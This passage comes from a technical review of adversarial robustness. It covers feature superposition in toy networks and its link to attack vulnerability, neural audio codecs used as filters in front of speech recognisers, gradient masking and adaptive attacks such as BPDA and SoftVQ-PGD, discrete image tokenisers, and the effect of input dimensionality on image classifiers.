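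A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions. In superposition, features outnumber dimensions, so some of the products vⱼᵀvᵢ with j ≠ i must be nonzero. The term "superposition" applies only if some decoder can still approximately recover each activation. Without that condition, it would also cover a network that had lost some of its features.

Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any one input. Few terms of the sum are then active, and interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that every contribution pushes the readout the same way. If the attacker can change the activations by a total ℓ2 length of ε, the readout of feature j moves by at most

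$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i (v_j^\top v_i)^2}$$

The sum now includes feature j itself, which contributes 1, so a feature that overlaps with no other moves by at most ε. The reciprocal of the sum is the feature's capacity in a sense that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. It is roughly the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself, and the capacities of all the features add up to at most m. An attacker can therefore shift a feature with a capacity of one quarter twice as far as a feature with its own dimension. (The link from capacity to worst shift is the present author's own step.)

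In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first suggested that attackers exploit interference. They studied small networks that compress sparse features and then reconstruct them. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of practical networks comes from interference.

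### The argmax task and the best attack

In the task that Stevinson and colleagues designed, each of k classes has its own block of input numbers, which count as evidence for that class. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The correct label is the class whose evidence has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and then computes one score per class:

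$$h = W_e x, \qquad z = W_d h$$

Each column of W_e is the direction along which one input number enters the representation. Row w_c of W_d is the direction along which the network reads class c. After training, the two directions for each class nearly coincide, and the networks label more than 95% of inputs correctly.

An experimenter can recompute the true label after an attack, which isn't possible with photographs. Stevinson and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's prediction without changing the true label.

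Their Proposition 1 gives the best attack from a source class s to a target class t. Among all perturbations of ℓ2 length at most ε, the one that most increases the target's score relative to the source's satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

A perturbation δ moves the representation by W_eδ, so it changes the score difference by (w_t − w_s)ᵀW_eδ. This is the inner product of δ with g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most ε‖g‖, and it reaches that value when δ points along g.

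The proposition holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. Superposition affects which inputs the attack uses. The change to an input number belonging to class c is proportional to v_cᵀ(w_t − w_s). If all the class directions are at right angles, this change is zero except for the source and target classes. If they overlap, the attacker can usually also use evidence about unrelated classes.

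### Five features in a plane

A small example, using the author's calculations, shows how much this helps the attacker. Five classes have one input feature each, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart in a plane. The encoder and decoder use the same directions. Only feature 0 is active, with a value of 1, so the scores are 1 for class 0, 0.309 for its neighbours (classes 1 and 4) and −0.809 for the other two.

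To flip the output to class 1, the attacker must close a gap of 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The vector g for this attack is (−0.691, 0.691, 1.118, 0, −1.118), which has length 1.859. The smallest sufficient perturbation therefore has length 0.691/1.859 = 0.372.

| Feature | Input before | Change | Input after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (source) | 1 | −0.138 | 0.862 | 0.655 |
| 1 (target) | 0 | +0.138 | 0.138 | 0.655 |
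| 2 | 0 | +0.224 | 0.224 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.809 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.224 | −0.224 | −0.250 |

The two scores are now equal, and any further push gives the wrong answer. The true label hasn't changed, since feature 0 is still by far the largest input. Features 2 and 4, which are neither source nor target, account for 72% of the perturbation's squared length.

Five directions at right angles need five dimensions. In that case, the smallest perturbation has length 0.707 and lowers feature 0 and raises feature 1, both to 0.5. The true label is also a tie at that point, so the input justifies the network's output.

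If the attacker of the pentagon could change only features 0 and 1, the required length would again be 0.707, and the true label would again reach a tie. The attacker's whole advantage therefore comes from changing the other features, which should have been irrelevant.

The example breaks the rule that inputs lie between 0 and 1, because it makes feature 4 negative. With the rule enforced, the attacker leaves feature 4 unchanged and needs a perturbation of length 0.465 instead of 0.372. The output still flips at a much smaller perturbation than the true label does.

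The pentagon is weaker for two reasons. Its class directions are less than a right angle apart, which brings the decision boundary nearer by a factor of 1.2. Its encoder also has a spectral norm of √2.5 ≈ 1.58, against 1 for the orthogonal encoder, so the same input change moves the representation further. Multiplying these factors gives the full ratio of 1.9 between 0.707 and 0.372.

### Do real attacks follow the formula?

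Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 on trained networks and compared the successful perturbations with those the formula predicts. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for thirty in ten and 0.92 for ninety in thirty. Random directions had a similarity of zero. Adding a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, gave the same similarity in the two larger cases.

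This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, the gradient of the classification loss is W_eᵀ times a weighted sum of differences between class directions. When one rival class dominates, the sum reduces to w_t − w_s. PGD should therefore find the predicted direction whether or not the features overlap.

Experiments that removed the overlap provide stronger evidence. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In another experiment, the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

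### Crowding or lack of width?

A narrow bottleneck has fewer dimensions and more features per dimension, and either might cause the harm. To separate these effects, Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes in bottlenecks of two and five dimensions. The last column adds this report's calculation for one active feature of value 1, with directions evenly spaced in a plane (at right angles in the two-class case).

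| Classes per dimension | Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | Calculated length needed to flip, 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 92.0% | 0.707 |
| 2 | 75.8% | 87.2% | 0.500 |
| 3 | 31.0% | 59.0% | 0.289 |
| 4 | 11.1% | 33.5% | 0.191 |

Robust accuracy falls steeply down both columns. The wider bottleneck is more robust in every row with crowding, so extra dimensions don't cause vulnerability in this task. The top row shows the reverse, possibly because an attacker has more wrong classes to target when there are five classes than when there are two.

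The pentagon calculation extends to any evenly spread set of directions and gives a reason for both patterns. The length needed to flip the output is

$$\frac{\|w_t - w_s\|}{2\sqrt{k/m}}$$

The denominator depends only on the number of classes per dimension. Adding dimensions while keeping this ratio fixed can only increase the numerator, by letting neighbouring directions move closer to right angles. At 2.5 classes per dimension, this raises the length from the pentagon's 0.372 towards 0.447, which is still below the 0.707 of an uncrowded encoder.

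The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of crowding, because adding classes to a fixed bottleneck also makes the task harder. The benefit of a wider bottleneck is less certain than the effect of crowding. An independent replication in 2026, with longer training and a stronger attack, also found that robustness fell with crowding, but it found a clear advantage for the wider bottleneck only at four classes per dimension.

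### Why attacks transfer

An attack transfers if a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Proposition 2 of Stevinson and colleagues gives a condition under which two networks have the same best attack. If the second network's directions are those of the first after a rotation or reflection Q, then

$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_t-w_s) = W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

because QᵀQ is the identity. Rotating the pentagon as a whole therefore changes nothing for the attacker.

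Suppose a second network puts the same five features around the pentagon in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. The angles between neighbours are the same, and fooling the network takes a perturbation of the same length. But the attack in the table above does not move this network's representation at all, because the attack's contributions cancel out (again the author's calculation).

To test whether real transfer depends on the arrangement, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, they came in pairs that tended to be active together. In the third, a cyclic pattern made neighbouring classes active together. The researchers then compared the angles between class directions across 45 pairs of networks.

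| Input data | Similarity of geometry (six classes, two dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Cyclic | 0.92 | 98% |

Stronger correlations leave fewer good ways to arrange the features, so separately trained networks end up alike and share weaknesses. The cancellation in the rearranged pentagon shows that geometry can have this effect on its own, although the three conditions also differ in their data.

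The same point limits an older explanation, which attributes vulnerability to low-rank weight matrices, such as those in some compressed networks. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix uses. The two pentagons have the same rank, yet the best attack on one has no effect on the other. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane, where the directions for the first two are at right angles. If the third direction lies midway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the third input. If the third direction lies 45° to the other side of the first, the same attack changes the third input more than the other two.

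### Image classifiers with an added bottleneck

Pixels aren't evidence for particular classes, so the formula doesn't apply directly to photographs. Stevinson and colleagues instead trained vision transformers, a common kind of image network, with a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they computed two lists with one entry per class. The first contains the amount the perturbation raises or lowers each class score, estimated from the gradients at the original image. The second contains each class direction's alignment with w_t − w_s, computed from the final layer's weights alone. They then correlated the two lists, leaving out the source and target classes because those entries would agree in any case.

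| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

These results use an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. STL-10 has too few labelled images to train a transformer, so its row comes from a ResNet-50, an older design. In one example, an attack that made a truck look like a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps.

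Tight bottlenecks greatly reduced the transformers' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't account for the pattern, because the correlation also fell in a ResNet-50 whose clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%. Trained on the same images, the ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.80 at the tightest bottleneck and 0.33 at the widest. Part of the trend may still be an effect of dimension. In two dimensions, a perturbation has few ways to move the representation towards the target, so the two lists can hardly differ.

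The correlations describe the shape of successful attacks, but not how easily attacks succeed. On CIFAR-10, widening the transformer's bottleneck from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but robust accuracy only rose from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on pictures with blur, noise and other ordinary damage rose along with clean accuracy, from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a general lack of capacity doesn't explain the adversarial failures.

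That conclusion is reasonable, but the same figures are evidence against the idea that superposition in the final layer is the main problem. Removing most of that superposition left the network almost as easy to attack. Of the pictures that the network labels correctly when clean, about 20% are still labeled correctly under attack with the tightest bottleneck and 15% with the widest. In the argmax task, an equally wide bottleneck stopped every attack. Any of the twelve transformer layers before the bottleneck could amplify a perturbation or contain its own superposition.

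The researchers also trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with no added bottleneck. They increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and counted the principal components needed to account for 95% of the variance in the 384-dimensional representation. As weight decay increased, this measure of effective dimension fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A network can therefore crowd its classes into a few dimensions even when many more are available. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may accidentally create vulnerabilities, but here they again measured the shape of attacks rather than their success.

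### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition is a major cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that reconstruct 100 sparse features from 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by changing how sparse the features were. For attacks built directly from the overlaps between features, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

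Vulnerability dipped, however, where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the readout of the other below zero, and the network's ReLU then sets it to zero. This may explain the dip, although Gorton and Lewis leave the question open. They conjecture that some arrangements of the same number of features are safer than others.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the adversarial training to see which features the network dropped. In a version with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, it dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels tested. The design makes this result likely, because the attack budget works out at roughly 1 from Elimadi's settings, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily swamp it. Dropping weak features reduces superposition, but the network may have dropped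 them because they were weak rather than because they overlapped with others.

In larger networks nobody knows the full list of features, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Representations from the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active directions, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But a robust network may also discard fine detail, which could make its representations easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

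Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They computed each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and defined the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four equally active features give F = 4, and F falls if one of them dominates. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

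Adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as double when networks had two classes to tell apart, but lowered it by up to 60% when they had ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, whereas one with little capacity has to lose some.

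These results contradict the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. They don't show that interference is harmless, because F measures how widely activity is spread, not the overlaps an attacker would use. F also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparisons rather than as a literal number of features. After reviewing these studies, Shi and colleagues consider the link between shared directions and vulnerability established in controlled examples. They regard it as unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks and whether vulnerability requires it. Stevinson and colleagues likewise claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

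### From engineered bottlenecks to pretrained encoders

Some standard networks have more classes than dimensions in their final layer. ResNet-18, for example, classifies images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions. A general-purpose encoder has no fixed set of classes, and a ten-class linear probe on 512 coordinates has ample room for ten orthogonal directions. Any harmful crowding would have to be among the encoder's own features, which have no labels and may be spread over many layers.

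An experiment by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that pretraining also changes the geometry. They took a vision transformer pretrained on about 14 million ImageNet pictures, added the same kind of bottleneck, so that ten classes still had to fit into too few dimensions, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between training runs. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 had placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together in every run. If attacks transfer because networks share a geometry, attacks that exploit this final layer should transfer less well between separately fine-tuned copies of the pretrained network. The transfer rates above come only from the argmax task, so they don't test this prediction.

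Stevinson and colleagues also ran a preliminary study on a CLIP encoder, which is trained to match images with captions. They used sparse autoencoders with 49,152 directions for its 768-dimensional representations. Replacing the representations of attacked images with the autoencoders' reconstructions raised accuracy from zero to only 1 or 2% in three of the four layers tested, and to 11% in a late layer. The reconstructions therefore preserve most of what makes the attacks work, so researchers could use them to look for interference among the encoder's own features. The study compares which features are active before and after an attack, but it doesn't test whether overlaps between features predict the perturbation.

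## Audio codecs: a bottleneck whose size can be set

An audio codec, such as MP3, compresses sound and later restores an approximation of it. In a neural codec, an encoder turns the sound into vectors, a quantiser replaces those vectors with entries from fixed lists, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. The lists are finite, so the number of bits is finite too, unlike in the continuous encoders discussed earlier. The user can also change that number without retraining, which makes codecs convenient for testing whether passing on more bits makes a system easier to attack.

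### Residual vector quantisation

Each fixed list is a codebook. Naming one entry out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of entries, so a single codebook soon becomes impractically large. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a codec that produces 75 vectors per second and sends 6,000 bits per second, or 80 bits per vector. A single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries. The SoundStream codec instead uses eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each, which also provide 80 bits but require only 8,192 stored vectors.

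The codebooks work in sequence. The first approximates the encoder's output r₁ by its nearest entry. The second approximates the error that remains, the third approximates the error remaining after that, and so on:

$$q_k = \arg\min_{e \in C_k}\|r_k - e\|_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

Here C_k is the k-th codebook. The decoder receives the sum q₁ + … + q_N, where N is the depth. This sum has the same dimension at every depth, so one decoder can handle them all. Zeghidour and colleagues train it to do so by varying the depth at random.

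Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022) introduced EnCodec in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*. Its 24 kHz version also produces 75 vectors per second and has up to 32 codebooks of 1,024 entries, so each codebook adds 750 bits per second. A depth of 2 gives 1,500 bits per second, a depth of 6 gives 4,500, and a depth of 32 gives 24,000. These figures are upper limits on the information in the codes, because some codes are predictable from earlier ones. Défossez and colleagues use that predictability to compress the codes by up to a further 40%.

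### What a few codebooks can hide

Suppose an encoder outputs a single number between −1 and 1, and there are three codebooks with four entries each. The first contains ±0.25 and ±0.75. The second contains the same values divided by 4, and the third contains them divided by 16. The table gives the restored value for three invented outputs.

| Codebooks used | Bits | 0.58 becomes | 0.61 becomes | 0.64 becomes |
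|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.578 | 0.609 | 0.641 |

If an attack moves the output from 0.58 to 0.61, a codec with one or two codebooks removes the change completely, while a third codebook restores it. But 0.58 and 0.61 might also represent two sounds that a listener needs to tell apart, and the codec needs the third codebook to keep them distinct, because the quantiser treats a perturbation and a genuine detail of the same size alike.

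Adding codebooks makes the reconstructed speech more accurate, with the largest gains coming from the earliest ones. Once the codebooks are fine enough to represent the perturbation, adding more also preserves the attack. This is a reason to expect a U-shaped relationship between depth and errors, with the fewest errors at some intermediate depth.

The argument assumes that the perturbation is still small when it reaches the quantiser. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) makes a similar assumption in arguing that codecs discard adversarial noise as redundant because people can hardly perceive it. But a change too small to hear can still move an encoder's output a long way, and even the first codebook may then pass it on.

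Quantisation hides many small changes but amplifies those that cross a boundary. In the table's two-codebook case, an attack that moves the output from 0.61 to 0.64 crosses the boundary at 0.625, and the restored value jumps by 0.125, about four times the original change. An attacker who knows the codebooks can aim for the boundaries.

### Codecs in front of a speech recogniser

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three pretrained codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) as filters between an attacked recording and a speech recogniser. The recognisers were the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and the recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They tested depths of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 32.

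The attacks used 100 PGD steps to raise the recogniser's loss, within an ℓ∞ budget on the waveform. The researchers scaled each recording so that its largest sample had magnitude 1, then let the attack change each sample by up to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Extra words can push it above 100%.

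With no codec and a budget of 0.001, the attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46%, while random noise within the same budget left it at 5.21%. At a budget of 0.02, the attack raised the error rate to 95.52% and the noise raised it to only 6.14%. The larger perturbation was not subtle, however. It lowered PESQ, a standard estimate of speech quality, from 4.64 to about 1.6. The recognisers were therefore vulnerable to the attack's particular pattern rather than to small disturbances in general.

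Prescott and colleagues first computed the attack against the recogniser alone and added the codec afterwards. Here they found the expected U shape, with the fewest errors at intermediate depths. The next table gives word error rates for 1,000 recordings at a budget of 0.001. The codecs ran at similar bitrates, except for MP3, which could not go below 8,000 bits per second.

| Codec | Bits per second | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
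|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 8,000 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus, a conventional codec | 4,500 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 4,500 | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 4,500 | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 4,400 | 8.9% | 5.2% |

MP3 and Opus made wav2vec 2.0 worse than it was with no codec, so they damaged the speech more than they helped against the attack. The neural codecs did much better at similar or lower bitrates, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine the result. The number of codebooks is an even poorer guide when comparing codecs, because Mimi needs all 32 of its codebooks to send about as many bits as EnCodec sends with 6.

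### When the gradient disappears

So far the attacker has ignored the codec. An attacker who knows about it would look for a perturbation that survives compression, but PGD needs a gradient, and a quantiser has no useful one. In the example with two codebooks, every output between 0.5 and 0.625 becomes 0.563. A small change to the input does not change the quantised value, so the gradient is zero, even though a slightly larger change would cross the boundary and make the value jump.

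An attack can therefore fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, and it has undermined many claims of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks designed to get around this defeated six completely and one partially.

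One such attack, BPDA, runs the real defence on the input but uses the derivative of a simpler function when it computes the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Developers of neural codecs make the same substitution at the quantiser because they couldn't train the encoder otherwise. Prescott and colleagues made it for the whole codec and averaged the gradient over eight copies of the recording, each with slight random noise added.

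The low error rates under this adaptive attack are better evidence of a poor attack than of a robust system. At a budget of 0.005, Whisper's word error rate was 7.10% with EnCodec, 7.03% with DAC and 7.04% with Mimi, using the same depths as in the table above. These rates are lower than those in the table, where the attacker had a fifth of the budget and ignored the codec. An attacker who knows about the codec can still ignore it, so more knowledge and a larger budget should never make the best attack weaker. The adaptive tests used 500 of the 1,000 recordings, which seems unlikely to explain such a consistent difference. Prescott and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the attack from its loss, which rose only modestly during optimisation.

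### Attacking through the quantiser

Their stronger attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all the entries. For a remaining error r, entry e_j receives the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r - e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|r - e_\ell\|^2/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how heavily the average weights the nearest entry. In the small example, an output of 0.61 leaves an error of −0.14 after the first codebook. With τ = 0.01, the second codebook's entry at −0.1875 gets a weight of 0.59 and the entry at −0.0625 gets 0.40. If the output rises to 0.62, these weights become 0.52 and 0.46. The real quantiser would still select −0.1875 in both cases, but the changing weights give the attacker a gradient that points towards the boundary.

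Prescott and colleagues lowered the temperature from about 1.0 to 0.1 during the attack, so that the average gradually approached the real choice. They then tested the finished perturbation on the ordinary codec. At a budget of 0.005, word error rates at shallow and intermediate depths were much higher than under either of the other attacks, and the advantage of intermediate depth largely disappeared. Errors often fell or levelled off as depth increased, but the pattern differed between codecs and recognisers, and DAC with Whisper was one exception.

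This weakens the case that fewer bits protect the recogniser. A plausible explanation is that when an attacker designs a perturbation to survive compression, discarding detail removes speech without removing much of the attack, so additional codebooks mostly help the recogniser. Coarse codebooks may even help the attacker, because crossing a boundary between their entries causes a larger jump.

The reason SoftVQ-PGD works so much better is less clear. Prescott and colleagues emphasise that it takes the codebooks into account, but it also uses the true derivatives of the codec's encoder and decoder, which the BPDA attack replaced along with the quantiser's. Prescott and colleagues didn't test an attack that kept those derivatives and treated only the quantiser as the identity function, which would separate the two explanations.

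They also used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth, and they don't claim it gives the worst case. A better-tuned attack could raise the error rate more at some depths than at others, so the new curves may not show the true effect of depth either. The experiments also leave out targeted attacks, which try to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence.

### Other discrete bottlenecks

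Image codecs show gradient masking even more clearly. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put several in front of an ImageNet classifier. With the Hyperprior codec, accuracy was 78.73% on clean images and 78.84% under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, so the system appeared perfectly robust. They then trained a second network to imitate the codec and used that network's gradients for the attack, and accuracy fell to 0.98%. In a longer test of the original attack, replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers made almost no difference, so those gradients had never contained useful information.

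Some of the protection may be real. Räber and colleagues also tested CRDR, a codec with a setting for how realistic its restored images should look. After 400 attack steps at the same budget, accuracy was 7.7% with low realism and 19.2% with high realism. The realistic version started with higher clean accuracy, but it also kept a larger share of it (31% against 17%). They suggest that plausible invented detail helps hide the perturbation and keeps the image similar to those the classifier was trained on. Accuracy depends heavily on the number of attack steps, since the realistic version still had 36.1% after ten.

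Image tokenisers use codebooks to turn a picture into a sequence of codes as input to another model. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked them by pushing the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original values before quantisation, which avoids the missing gradient. Classifiers using UniTok, a tokeniser with several codebooks, averaged 84.1% accuracy on clean images from three datasets and 0.0% under attack with a budget of 2/255. Fine-tuning the encoder on attacked images, without labels, raised accuracy under attack to 65.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 77.8%. Fine-tuning did not change the codebooks or the maximum number of bits, so most of UniTok's vulnerability came from how its encoder used the codes rather than from how many it had.

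Robustness gained through fine-tuning doesn't always carry over to a different attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned encoders on only 128 images per dataset. The encoders resisted the kind of attack used in training but mostly failed when an attacker optimised through the tokeniser, its decoder and a diagnostic classifier together. The much smaller training set may explain the difference from UniTok, although the training objective also differed.

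Loughzali and colleagues also compared two ways of attacking the codes. One attack stopped pushing a vector once its code had changed, while the other kept going. On MedITok, a medical tokeniser, both changed about 99% of the codes. A linear probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.919 to 0.868 under the attack that stopped, and to 0.239 under the one that continued, which moved the vectors about twice as far. A changed code can evidently mean almost the same thing as the original, so the share of codes changed is a poor measure of the harm an attack does.

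## Image networks: added dimensions, compression and size

Ordinary image classifiers have no bitrate setting, so researchers vary their capacity by changing how many pixels they receive, how their weights are distributed or how many weights they have. Three recent studies seem to contradict one another. In one, extra dimensions make a network fragile. In another, concentrating a network's weights in a few directions makes it fragile. In the third, the most robust networks are those whose classes take up the fewest dimensions.

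### Pixels that never change

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, inserted constant pixels into CIFAR-10 pictures before training a ResNet-18 on them. An expansion factor of 5 turns each 32×32 picture into a 160×160 grid, in which one pixel in 25 is original and the rest have a fixed value. The inserted pixels add no information about the picture, and the network needs no extra weights to process them. Bai and colleagues reason that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and that constant inputs reduce this redundancy and make training easier.

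They attacked the expanded grid with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the attack could also change the inserted pixels. They then repeated the test with a reset that returns every inserted pixel to its training value just before the image enters the network. In the table, AutoAttack is a standard set of several strong attacks, and BIM is a ten-step attack related to PGD.

| | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM |
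|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 90.47% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Expanded pictures | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Expanded pictures, inserted pixels reset | 95.63% | 88.11% | 86.25% | 60.02% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the network learned to depend on the constants staying fixed, so its loss rises steeply when an attack changes them. They see this sensitivity as the trade-off for the extra accuracy gained in training, and say the reset removes the vulnerability by undoing the attack's changes to the constants.

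The ordinary network already had almost no robustness. It could lose at most 0.11 percentage points under any of these attacks, so the table doesn't show that robustness fell. A smaller attack budget or a more robust starting network would have made the test fairer.

The recovery after the reset is also weaker evidence than it looks. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing the inserted pixels used none of the budget for the original ones, and PGD's sign steps move both by the same amount. The changes to the original pixels remained after the reset, but PGD had chosen them to work together with the changes that the reset erased. The attack didn't account for the reset, much as one attacker in the codec experiments ignored the codec. An attacker who knew about the reset could hold the inserted pixels fixed and run PGD on the original 3,072 numbers. Bai and colleagues don't report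 that test, and they say that they aren't claiming an undefeatable defence.

Some of Bai and colleagues' other results count against the explanation. The first layer of the network slides a small filter across the grid, moving it a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, at each step. They tried three strides and eight expansion factors. This table shows some of the results, with accuracy under attack averaged over five attacks.

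| Stride | Expansion factor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 95.13% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.10% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 2 | 93.33% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 4 | 95.39% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 5 | 95.63% | 81.87% |
| 3 | 5 | 95.70% | 83.19% |
| 4 | 5 | 95.44% | 87.12% |

In the top four rows the reset restores nothing. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network learns the rule about constant pixels less sharply when stride and spacing line up. There may be a simpler reason, though this is our inference and not theirs. Only in those four cases is the stride a multiple of the expansion factor, so each filter weight multiplies either only original pixels or only inserted ones. The inserted value in these runs appears to have been 0. A weight that only multiplies 0 has no effect on the training loss, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. The trained network therefore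 ignores the inserted pixels, and resetting them changes nothing.

If that is right, those four networks gained most or all of the extra clean accuracy without any steep slopes along the inserted pixels, and they were just as fragile. The gain may instead come from giving the later layers a finer grid to work on. At a stride of 2, the first layer reduces an ordinary picture to 16×16 positions, but one expanded by a factor of 5 to 80×80.

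### Pictures with more detail

Constant pixels add dimensions to an image but no detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) increased both together by varying image resolution. They shrank high-resolution pictures from three collections to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate networks at each size, 192 in all. They used four network designs and trained each one without a defence and with each of three defences.

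Their version of PGD had effectively no budget and took small steps until the network made a mistake. The researchers recorded the mean squared change per pixel value. The table gives the change sufficient to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The pictures show 15 kinds of vegetable seeds. The last two columns are the author's own conversions.

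| Pixels per side | Numbers per picture | Mean squared change | Typical change in brightness levels (of 255) | Total ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000242 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000100 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000736 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000432 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimensions are added. This holds when an attacker must keep the change to each pixel small, which is what matters to a human viewer, but the larger images were harder to attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget.

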